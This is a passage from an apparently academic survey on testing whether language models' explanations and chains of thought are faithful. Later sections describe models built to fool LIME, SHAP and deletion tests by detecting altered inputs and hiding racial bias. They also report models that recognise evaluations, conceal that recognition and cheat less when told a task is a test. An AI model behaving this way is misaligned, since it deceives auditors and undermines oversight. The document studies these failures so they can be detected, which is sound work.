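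Choosing a test to suit the explanation's purpose helps evaluators avoid mixing different claims. A loan applicant who wants to correct an error needs to know the effect of changing one entry, while an auditor looking for a concealed cause needs a test that can detect omissions. But a test that suits the purpose may still be unreliable, and one setting can have several purposes, as the loan example shows. An interested party could also pick a test that favours it. Shanklin and colleagues note that ambiguity can let companies select explanations that are hard to contest. Evaluators should therefore choose the test and state their reasons before they see any results, particularly since training a model to pass one test may not improve its score on another.

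Dhaini and colleagues recommend reporting disagreement between tests as measurement uncertainty. This is right when the tests measure the same claim, but an error bar around the average of comprehensiveness and sufficiency would not describe a real quantity. Sun likewise notes that different tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Separate scores keep information that an average would lose, such as the fact that Attribution C names features that the score depends on heavily but that are far from enough to produce it.

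A sensible default is to choose one main test that suits the purpose, repeat it with changes that should not affect the result, and report tests of other claims beside it, labelling each test with the claim it checks. Without those labels, readers may trust whichever result they already favoured, as Krishna and colleagues' participants did.

Agreement between tests also needs checking. GPT-2 scored 100% on both the hint test and the paraphrasing test, and anyone who ran only those two would have thought that each confirmed the other. They agreed because both give high scores to models that ignore edits. To find out whether a test can detect false explanations, an evaluator has to try it on explanations known to be false.

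## Testing the tests on cases with known answers

A faithfulness test should give a true explanation a better score than a false one. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, named this ability diagnosticity and defined it as

D(F) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v)

Here u and v are two explanations of the same prediction. The condition u ≻ v means u is more faithful than v, and u ≻_F v means the test F rates u as more faithful. Diagnosticity is therefore the probability that F gives the higher rating to the more faithful explanation in such a pair.

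Chan and colleagues point out a paradox in this definition. Estimating diagnosticity requires pairs whose order is known, but nobody can be sure of the order while researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness. Chan and colleagues therefore used pairs whose order was very probable. One attribution in each pair came from a real method, such as LIME or integrated gradients, and the other gave every word a random number between 0 and 1. The random numbers have no connection to the model, so the real method's attribution is almost certain to be more faithful. If every pair has a probability above 1 − ε of being in the assumed order, the estimate is within ε of the true diagnosticity.

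They tried six tests on two text classifiers. Comprehensiveness ranked 77% of the pairs correctly for BERT, a language model from 2018, and 76% for a smaller network. Sufficiency ranked 74% and 75% correctly. The worst test, which checks only whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted label, ranked 8% and 10% correctly. Deleting one word rarely changes the label, so most pairs tied, and ties counted as failures. Even if each tie had counted as half a success, the 8% would have risen to at most 54%.

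Telling a real attribution from random numbers is a modest requirement, and the comparison may favour some tests. Two of the methods that supplied the real attributions, LIME and single-word deletion, work by removing words, as does comprehensiveness. These methods may therefore have an advantage on comprehensiveness, similar to the one a method has on infidelity when the evaluator picks perturbations that match it.

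### Why random text is not enough

Random numbers can serve as a false attribution because they have the same form as a real one. Nine random scores for the film review look like any other nine scores, so a test can identify them as false only by checking them against the model. Nine random words, however, are not an explanation. A test might give them a bad score only because they are nonsense, which would not show that it could detect a fluent but false explanation. A fluent sentence written without looking at the model avoids this problem but may happen to be true.

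In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) solved this by editing two copies of the model so that both gave the same answer for different reasons. In their example, one copy is edited to represent Rihanna as a researcher and the other to represent her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful only to the first copy, and the explanation that calls her a lawyer is faithful only to the second. Both explanations are false in the real world, so neither is more plausible than the other.

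The evaluator runs the test on one copy with both explanations. The test gets 1 point if it gives the faithful explanation the higher score, half a point for a tie and 0 otherwise. The test's causal diagnosticity is its average over many pairs, and random scoring would give 0.5.

Besides fact-checking, Zaman and Srivastava used three other tasks:

- Analogy: the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to _". One copy holds that Lyon is the capital of France, so it can use only the fact that Paris is a French city.
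- Object counting: the model counts the fruits among an apple, a dog and a grape. One copy classes the dog as a fruit and the apple as an animal, so both copies answer "two".
- Multi-step questions: the model says whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood, who has seven. One copy holds that Baldwin has three children and the other that he has four.

For the main results, they edited the models by putting the new facts in the prompt. They wrote the explanations themselves, because a model's own explanation might not mention the fact that differed between the two copies.

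### Which tests recognised the faithful explanation

The table gives the causal diagnosticity of each test, first for Qwen 2.5 7B and then for Gemma 2 9B. Simulatability applies to post-hoc explanations, and the tests that corrupt the reasoning apply to chains of thought. CC-SHAP, which compares what the answer and the explanation depend on, applies to both.

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step |
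|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Filler | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
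| Added mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |

The filler test was the most reliable overall. It beat chance on every task with both models, ranging from 0.56 to 0.89, although it was significantly better than all the other tests only on fact-checking. Several of the other tests' results were below 0.5, meaning the test scored the false explanation higher more often than the true one. This happened with the paraphrasing test on the counting task for both models.

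The simplest form of simulatability was useless here. Both explanations in a pair lead to the same answer, so nearly every pair tied. A version with related questions might have done much better. For example, an observer who read that Rihanna was a researcher would expect the model to answer "yes" when asked whether she was one, and only one of the two copies would do so.

The filler test's success may have little to do with filler. Its score is the probability of the answer with the explanation, minus the probability with filler in its place. Zaman and Srivastava also tried a version that replaces the whole explanation with the same three filler tokens, whatever its length. The second probability is then identical for both explanations in a pair, so the test only compares the model's confidence in the answer after each explanation. The copy that treats Rihanna as a researcher should be more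 confident when given an explanation that agrees with this than when given one that contradicts it. This can work within a matched pair, but evaluators normally have only one explanation for each answer, and the score then also depends on how hard the question is.

### Finer scores and gentler damage

The corruption tests originally measured only whether the answer changed. For the table above, Zaman and Srivastava measured how far the answer's probability fell. Suppose that replacing the true explanation with filler lowers the probability of "no" from 0.95 to 0.70, and replacing the false one lowers it from 0.85 to 0.70. The answer stays "no" both times, so the original tests would score the two explanations equally, even though the probability falls by 0.25 for the true one and 0.15 for the false one.

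On fact-checking with Qwen, using probabilities instead of yes-or-no results raised the filler test's score from 0.500 to 0.828 and early answering's from 0.496 to 0.756. Paraphrasing got worse on three of the four tasks. Still, the yes-or-no versions generally scored so close to 0.5 that an evaluator with access to probabilities should use them.

The tests also improved when they damaged explanations in a more natural way. Early answering originally kept the first third of an explanation's characters, which often cut a sentence or even a word in half. When Zaman and Srivastava made the shortened text grammatical, the results for the two models moved closer together on every task except analogy. The filler test originally replaced every character with three dots, and it generally became more accurate with a single short run of filler instead. The choice of symbol made little difference, even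 between dots and the rarely used paragraph sign.

Hooker and colleagues' lesson from grey pixels therefore holds for written reasoning, and it also applies to deletion tests of word scores. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) compared ordinary deletion with a softer way of disturbing the words. The softer version raised the average diagnosticity of comprehensiveness from 0.394 to 0.529 and that of sufficiency from 0.349 to 0.462. Both tests clearly improved but were still close to 0.5.

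### How reliable are the edited pairs?

A pair has a known answer only if the edit worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring how well each model predicted the two explanations, since a successfully edited model should predict the faithful one better. This was true of nearly all pairs in fact-checking but fewer than half in the analogy task, probably because the models had learned the real capitals too well for the edits to replace them.

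The researchers therefore regard the analogy results as unreliable. CC-SHAP's lowest and highest scores, 0.32 and 0.94, both come from that task. On the other three tasks, its scores ranged only from 0.44 to 0.66, so it looks more like a weak test than an erratic one.

Putting the new fact in the prompt also means that the faithful explanation repeats something the model has just read, so a test might detect the repetition instead of the reason for the answer. The researchers also tried MEMIT, which avoids this problem by storing the new fact in the model's weights. Average results for Qwen were similar with both methods, except on fact-checking, where many of the MEMIT edits failed.

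The explanations are artificial too. In a comparison on Qwen, the tests generally did slightly better with the composed explanations than with ones the model had written, though the difference was not statistically significant. The main experiments used only models with 7 and 9 billion parameters.

Causal diagnosticity cannot assess hint and inserted-word tests, which researchers most often use to look for hidden causes. These tests need the model to write a new explanation after the prompt has changed, so an evaluator cannot supply a ready-made pair of explanations. The comparison also left out tests that unlearn a reasoning step. According to Sun, a 2026 study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled content, which should make no difference, can also change the scores substantially. Some chains may therefore pass because of side effects of the unlearning.

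### Labels from human readers

Edited models provide known answers for artificial explanations. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses ordinary chains of thought labeled by people. The more than 1,000 chains came from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering questions about logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biomedicine.

Two experts in language model reasoning marked each chain as faithful or unfaithful. They looked for signs that the model had invented the reasoning to justify an answer it had already chosen, or that the steps did not connect the question to the answer. Skipped steps were the most common sign, at 24% of those recorded, followed by selective explanation at 20%.

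Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.81 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. But these values are for the final labels, so they don't measure how often two people would independently reach the same verdict. The annotators first labelled the chains separately, then discussed their disagreements and tried to persuade each other, and the researchers discarded the cases that remained unresolved.

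Shen and colleagues then compared eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chains, including random guessing. A language model acting as a judge came closest to the human labels in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, as measured by the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. However, the judge and the annotators both worked from the written chain, so they could agree and still both be wrong about how the model had reached its answer.

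The judge scored lower on chains from the more advanced models, and Shen and colleagues suggest that these models write more deceptive explanations. But part of the drop occurs because F1 tends to fall when fewer chains are unfaithful. On the algebra questions, random guessing had an F1 of 40.7 on chains from Qwen 2.5 7B and 10.1 on those from GPT-4o-mini.

### Unfaithful chains and wrong answers

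*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analysed the same labels and found that they were closely related to whether the answer was correct. Of the 340 chains labelled unfaithful, 233 (about 69%) led to wrong answers. The share depends on the version of the data, and the counts in the benchmark's own paper give 52%. Until July 2026, the documentation also reversed the codes for correct and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two groups.

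One of the tests they examined deletes a single step of the chain at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability:

score = (1/T) Σ |P(a | chain) − P(a | chain without step i)|

T is the number of steps and a is the model's answer. A higher score is supposed to indicate a more faithful chain. The table shows how many chains had each label and their average score, which covers only the two models for which scores were available.

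| Answer | Label | Chains | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Faithful | 682 | 0.230 |
| Correct | Unfaithful | 107 | 0.405 |
| Wrong | Faithful | 281 | 0.371 |
| Wrong | Unfaithful | 233 | 0.397 |

The chains that led faithfully to correct answers got the lowest scores. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can solve it again when a step is missing, so deleting the step changes little. Corruption tests have this weakness on easy questions, and here it reversed the ranking.

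They measured each test by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, where 0.5 is chance. Step deletion scored 0.349 overall. Treating every wrong answer as a sign of an unfaithful chain scored 0.696, better than any test based on formulas, but this method is useful only for comparison because an evaluator would need to know the correct answers. The results within each group are more informative.

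| Signal of unfaithfulness | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low step-deletion score, as intended | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| High step-deletion score | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Steps that do not follow from earlier text | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Number of steps | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Language model as judge | 0.83 | 0.68 |

On wrong answers, none of the formula-based signals was detectably better than chance, although the data could not rule out a small effect. On correct answers, checking whether each step followed from the earlier text helped, but mainly because unfaithful chains tended to be longer. Only the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was clearly better than chance in both groups, and it too was worse on wrong answers, where people most need to know what went wrong.

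### Can a reader know what the model computed?

The benchmark's labels are open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgements of faithfulness, but annotators can still find some evidence in the text. If a chain's reasoning supports option B but its answer is option C, with no comment on the switch, something other than the stated reasoning must have produced the answer.

Other signs are much weaker evidence of unfaithfulness. A skipped step makes a bad argument, but the model may have skipped it too, and then the chain accurately records poor reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues think the annotators could probably see whether the answer was correct, which might have made them more suspicious of chains that led to wrong answers. This could partly explain why unfaithful labels are concentrated among those chains.

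When a chain reads well, annotators can also miss hidden causes, such as the patient's sex in the thyroid diagnoses. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning, then removed them to see whether the answer became less probable. In a case study, some of the features that mattered most were likewise missing from the written reasoning.

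Some evidence suggests that the labels reflect more than wording. On Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers, a probe on the model's internal activations predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.67, while a classifier given only the text did no better than chance. But Angdembay and colleagues recorded the activations by feeding the finished chain back into the model, so the probe may have detected Llama's response to a weak argument instead of a trace of how it had reached the answer.

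Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their labels rest on visible signs and leave it to future work to check whether those signs match the model's decision process. Until someone does, the labels are best treated as expert judgements of how convincingly a chain accounts for its answer.

### Tasks whose answers reveal the steps

A better source of known answers is a task that the model could hardly have completed without a particular intermediate step. Suppose a prompt lists 500 cities, each with a random four-digit code, and asks for the code of the city where a certain novelist was born. If the model gives Dublin's code, it almost certainly identified Dublin, because only the list connects the question to that number. A chain of thought would then be right about this step if it named Dublin and wrong if it named Cork. The code would not reveal how the model knew where the novelist was born.

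Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva built tasks on this principle in 2026. Sun describes them as tasks whose outputs can reveal which intermediate computations must have taken place. Angdembay and colleagues report that tests that perturb the reasoning scored below chance against the constructed answers in these tasks, which agrees with their own result for step deletion on human labels. Sun cautions that these known answers are tied to particular tasks. In the example with the cities, a test could be trained to check for one name and still be unable to judge an explanation of a film review or a medical diagnosis.

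The same benchmark, BonaFide, also contains chains from models that followed a misleading hint, which count as faithful if they acknowledge the hint. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, ran several detectors on these chains and on those from FaithCoT-Bench. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful chains and the share of unfaithful chains that a detector classifies correctly. With Qwen3-4B running the tests, early answering scored 0.54 on BonaFide and 0.72 on the questions about common misconceptions, while a measure of information gain scored 0.74 on BonaFide and 0.55 on those questions. Either detector could look good or nearly useless depending on which set of known answers the evaluator chose.

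Their own detector, which reads internal activations, reached 0.85 on BonaFide. The activations came from Qwen3-4B as it processed chains that other models had written. They can help to recognise whether a text acknowledges a hint, which is what the BonaFide labels record, but they cannot show what the original models computed.

### Do constructed cases resemble ordinary ones?

Angdembay and colleagues built two kinds of unfaithful chain to test whether constructed cases are a good substitute for cases labelled by people. For the first, they gave a model the correct answer to a maths problem and told it to write convincing steps leading to it. For the second, they took problems that the model had got wrong, suggested the correct answer and kept the chains that reached it without mentioning the suggestion.

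Even the hint cases were less certain than they seemed. When the researchers gave Llama the same problems again without the hint, it solved 59% of them, so in many cases it might have reached the correct answer anyway. Only 47 of its 185 problems remained after two further attempts without the hint. Evaluators who plant hints therefore have a strong reason to sample several answers before concluding that a hint changed anything.

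Probes could distinguish justifications written to order from genuine solutions in all seven models tested, but those probes did no better than chance on the human-labelled chains. For Llama, probes trained on the hint cases carried over to the labelled chains with wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.62, but for Qwen, probes trained on the same kind of maths problems did not. An evaluator who had checked a detector only on justifications written to order would have greatly overestimated how well it worked on the labelled chains.

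## When models are trained to pass the tests

A test that distinguishes faithful from unfaithful explanations can stop working once someone trains a model to pass it. Researchers showed this for feature attributions before anyone tried it with language models' self-explanations.

### Biased models that looked innocent

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and has to get it past a regulator who will examine it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods rely on altered inputs, which are often easy to recognise because they combine values in ways that real records do not.

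The researchers built a model that exploited this. A detector first classified each record as real or altered. For real records, the model used race alone to predict whether the defendant would reoffend. For altered records, it used a made-up feature unrelated to race.

They tested it on records of defendants in Florida. The made-up feature replaced race as the most important one in all of LIME's explanations and 84% of SHAP's. Yet on real defendants, the version built to fool LIME always made the same decision as the openly racist rule, and the version built to fool SHAP did so 91% of the time. The deception failed when the detector could not distinguish altered records from real ones, and both methods then correctly ranked race first.

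Deletion tests have the same weakness. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) added a detector to a classifier of film reviews. If the detector recognised a review with its highlighted words missing, the system set its confidence in the original label to zero. This raised the comprehensiveness score of attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for complete reviews. Even the score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the detector. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

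### What training can change

A language model that explains itself uses the same weights to answer and to explain, so training can change its explanations, its behaviour or both.

Suppose the film-review model gives "superb" as the reason for its rating, when the rating depends on the word "but". The model fails a redaction test because its rating stays the same without "superb". Any of the three changes in the table would make it pass.

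| What training changes | Reason the model gives | What decides its rating of an intact review | Does it pass? | Is the explanation true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "superb" | "but" | No | No |
| The explanation | "but" | "but" | Yes | Yes |
| The behaviour | "superb" | "superb" | Yes | Yes |
| The response to redaction marks | "superb" | "but" | Yes | No |

If training changes only how the model responds to redaction marks, the result is much like Hsia and colleagues' trick, though it could happen without anyone intending it.

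A change in behaviour is harder to judge because the explanation becomes true, but of a different model. A developer who wanted ratings to depend on the acting would be pleased, while an auditor investigating the original model's past ratings would learn nothing from the new explanation.

### Training on explanations built from attributions

Doi and colleagues trained the Tulu-2 models to give more faithful explanations. For each text, they took the word whose redaction most affected the model's answer and used it to write an explanation for the model to imitate. The explanation took one of three forms: naming the word, redacting it from the text, or replacing it with a word that should reverse the answer, such as "love" for "hate".

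They trained on 50,000 of these explanations at a time, plus 10,000 examples from the model's earlier training to preserve its other abilities. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed for the larger model, which judged the sentiment of social media posts. For comparison, the last column shows the results for a model they trained on the correct sentiment labels instead of explanations.

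| Form of explanation | Before training | After training on explanations | After training on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a word | 14.0 | 25.5 | 14.1 |
| Redacting a word | 11.0 | 20.4 | 8.0 |
| Replacing a word | 30.3 | 59.5 | 27.0 |

Training on explanations improved 15 of the 18 scores across both models, three tasks and three forms of explanation. Some of the improvement carried over to forms the models had not practised. For example, models trained only to name words also got better at redacting and replacing them.

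This is weaker evidence of a general skill than it may seem, because the researchers used redaction to choose the word in every training explanation, and two of the three tests also use redaction. The gain on the word-replacement test is more convincing because the edited text contains no redaction marks. However, none of the three forms of explanation is free-form prose.

The gains carried over less well to new tasks. After the larger model learned to name words in social media posts, its score rose by 7.2 percentage points on pairs of sentences and by 4.4 points on news headlines. Models that learned to redact or replace words had difficulty with new tasks. When the models could use any number of words, only those that learned to name words improved consistently at each length of explanation.

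The larger model's accuracy on news headlines fell from 81.5% to 59.7% after it learned to name words, so more than a fifth of its answers must have changed. Doi and colleagues nevertheless concluded that training had not seriously harmed the models' ability to classify texts. A model that has become less sure of its answers may change them more readily when any word is missing, which would raise its faithfulness score even if its explanations were no better. Testing the model with random words redacted, both before and after training, would show how much of the gain in faithfulness came from this.

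On the word-replacement test, the trained model passed 59.5% of the time, although the explanations it had learned from had passed only 43.5% of the time with the original model. The trained model may have learned to choose better replacements, or its answers may have become easier to reverse.

### Rewarding the right mentions

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The researchers inserted into each prompt either a random word or an opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer was C. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the decision or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions had changed the decision, so always or never mentioning them would earn only 0.5 on average.

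The table shows the phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention. The training questions came from the familiar datasets, and the researchers tested on different questions from those datasets.

| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets, before | Familiar datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
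| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The gains were large on familiar datasets. On new datasets, the gains for random words nearly disappeared, but Qwen's skill with opinions carried over fully. But the opinions always used phrases from the same short list, so Qwen may have learned to look for wording such as "my teacher believes". Its score of 0.69 shows that the skill works on new questions, but doesn't show whether it extends to new kinds of influence.

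Training transferred little between random words and opinions. The one notable result was Llama's score of 0.178. According to the results table, this model was trained on opinions and was explaining the effect of random words, but the paper's discussion gives the reverse. Qwen showed no comparable effect on the familiar datasets.

The reward also doesn't depend on what the explanation says about the inserted word. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and Llama is asked what Remy will want to do next. Inserting the odd word "tutorially" into one option made Llama switch to a different one, which said that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, Llama's explanation mentioned "tutorially" in passing and earned the full reward, but it never said that the word had affected the choice. It also contradicted Llama's answer by saying that Remy would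 not worry about accuracy.

The researchers checked for some kinds of cheating and found no sign that the models were copying more of the prompt to raise the odds of including the right word. The explanations did get shorter, particularly when they left out the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention something irrelevant, but they also give readers less information.

In a separate experiment, models were trained to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They improved at this on familiar datasets but still left influential insertions out of their explanations. A model that can identify an influence when asked may therefore still not disclose it unprompted.

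The main uncertainty is whether training also changed the model's decisions. Before training, the researchers determined which insertions mattered, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from the decisions moving towards the old labels, but they did not measure how much the decisions moved.

### Training on one test and measuring the others

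*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced FaithMATE, a method for checking whether gains on one faithfulness test carry over to others. A model writes several chains of thought for each question, and the researchers score them with one test. They then train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and run the remaining tests on the trained model.

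The experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA (logic). The tests were FUR, which makes a model unlearn a reasoning step; the four ways of corrupting a chain of thought; and CC-SHAP, which compares the parts of the input that the answer and the explanation depend on. CC-SHAP was too slow for training, so it was used only for evaluation. The table shows how often a score improved on a test that the model had not trained on.

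| Test used for training | Tests used for measurement | OpenBookQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Corruption tests and CC-SHAP | 24 of 30 | 23 of 25 |
| One corruption test | The other corruption tests | 45 of 72 | 51 of 72 |

About half the scores would have risen by chance, so 45 of 72 is only a modest success. Sun and colleagues recommend training on unlearning because its gains carry over more consistently.

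The evidence for that recommendation is weaker than the table suggests. Training on a corruption test improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), close to the 85% for transfer in the opposite direction. The figure of 23 out of 25 also leaves out Llama trained by imitation on LogiQA, where imitation worked much less well than learning from pairs of chains.

The corruption tests differed in how much training on them improved the unlearning score. On LogiQA, training on the filler test produced about 79% of the gain from training on unlearning directly, while training on early answering produced 23%. Most changes in the study were small. The average gain across all tests was 0.013 for imitation and 0.020 for learning from pairs, and most scores can range from −1 to 1.

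Training on added mistakes also made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases, probably because a model does well on the added-mistakes test by changing its answer and on the paraphrasing test by keeping it. A model trained to react to errors may also react to harmless rewording.

Combining the weight changes from two versions of Llama, one trained on early answering and the other on the filler test, showed the same conflict. The combined model's early-answering score rose from 0.12 before any training to 0.38, and its filler score rose from 0.15 to 0.38. But its paraphrasing score, which should be close to zero, worsened from −0.022 to −0.040, so reporting only the first two scores would have made the result look better than it was.

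A model could improve on all six tests and still omit from its explanations an influence like that of the patient's sex in the thyroid diagnoses. The study left out hint tests, which check for such omissions, because their results depend on how the evaluator decides whether an explanation acknowledges the hint.

The models' answers also changed. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every case, by an average of about 6 or 8 points depending on the training method. This side effect is welcome, but it means the trained models were no longer explaining the same set of decisions.

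### Separating real improvement from passing the test

An evaluator can check whether an improvement is real by testing new kinds of planted cause, using a different kind of test, and seeing whether the model's decisions have changed. Hase and Potts (2026) did all three in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

The researchers added hints to questions and had a second model, the observer, read the reasoning and predict what the first model would have answered without the hint. Reasoning counted as faithful if it led to a correct prediction. When it didn't, the first model rewrote it to admit the hint's influence, and the researchers trained that model on the new version. On pairs of sentences, the share of influenced answers that the observer detected rose from 12% to 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%.

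To test models on new kinds of cause, Hase and Potts used six hints for training and six others for testing. Their score combined the detection rate with the rate of recognising that a hint had no effect, so a model that always reported an effect would score zero. On the unseen hints, GPT-OSS-120B reached 81% when its training included rewritten reasoning, but only about 67% with reinforcement learning alone, although both methods had the same goal.

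Those hints all pointed towards an answer. The researchers also trained Qwen3-235B on hints against an answer, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect. The score rose only from 53% to 57%, while it rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. A new hint therefore needs to be of a different kind, and changing "my teacher" to "my colleague" would be a weak check.

Hase and Potts also trained models to write reasoning that helped the observer predict answers to related questions, with no hints involved. They found no transfer between this skill and admitting to hints. The best held-out test is one that a model using the most likely shortcut would fail. If a model has been trained on redaction, an evaluator can replace words with ordinary alternatives. If it has been trained to mention inserted words, the evaluator can require it to explain what effect those words had.

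**Changes in decisions.** A simple check is to give the original and trained models the same unaltered inputs and count how many answers differ. Hase and Potts added a second observer, which saw the model's answer but not its reasoning. In the hint tests, this observer did about as well after training as before, so the gain must have come from the reasoning. On related questions about everyday ethics and law, this observer improved. They concluded that the gains there came from answers becoming easier to predict, not from more informative reasoning.

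An improvement in a model's explanations can be real even if its decisions have changed. But if they have, the evaluator has to work out again which factors influence the trained model before scoring its explanations. The evaluator can't assume that the explanations reflect the new behaviour, because Guo and colleagues found that they followed a model's changed behaviour only when training included a penalty to limit the change.

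Disclosing an influence does not remove it either. When a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and suggested that it was not, the trained GPT-OSS-120B first argued that it was wrong, then wrote that it would change its answer to agree with the user. The model still deferred to the user, but a reader could now see that it did.

### When the model recognises the test

A held-out test is less useful if the model can tell that it is a test. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which used readings of the model's internal activity. The auditors scored 43% of transcripts as showing that the model had recognised a test and that this had shaped one of its choices. Models often do not disclose that they suspect a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI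 Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

A model can behave very differently when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

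Explanations may respond in the same way. Hase and Potts found that simply describing their test in the prompt made Qwen3-235B's reasoning more revealing. A model's explanation might therefore mention a Stanford professor's opinion, a hint used in many published tests, but omit a similar influence in an ordinary conversation. The model's score would then be accurate for tests but too high for everyday use. Similarly, the records that LIME generated revealed only how Slack and colleagues' model treated records it classified as altered. An evaluator can estimate this effect by placing hints in real user requests and comparing how often the model's explanations mention them with and without a line identifying the request as a test.
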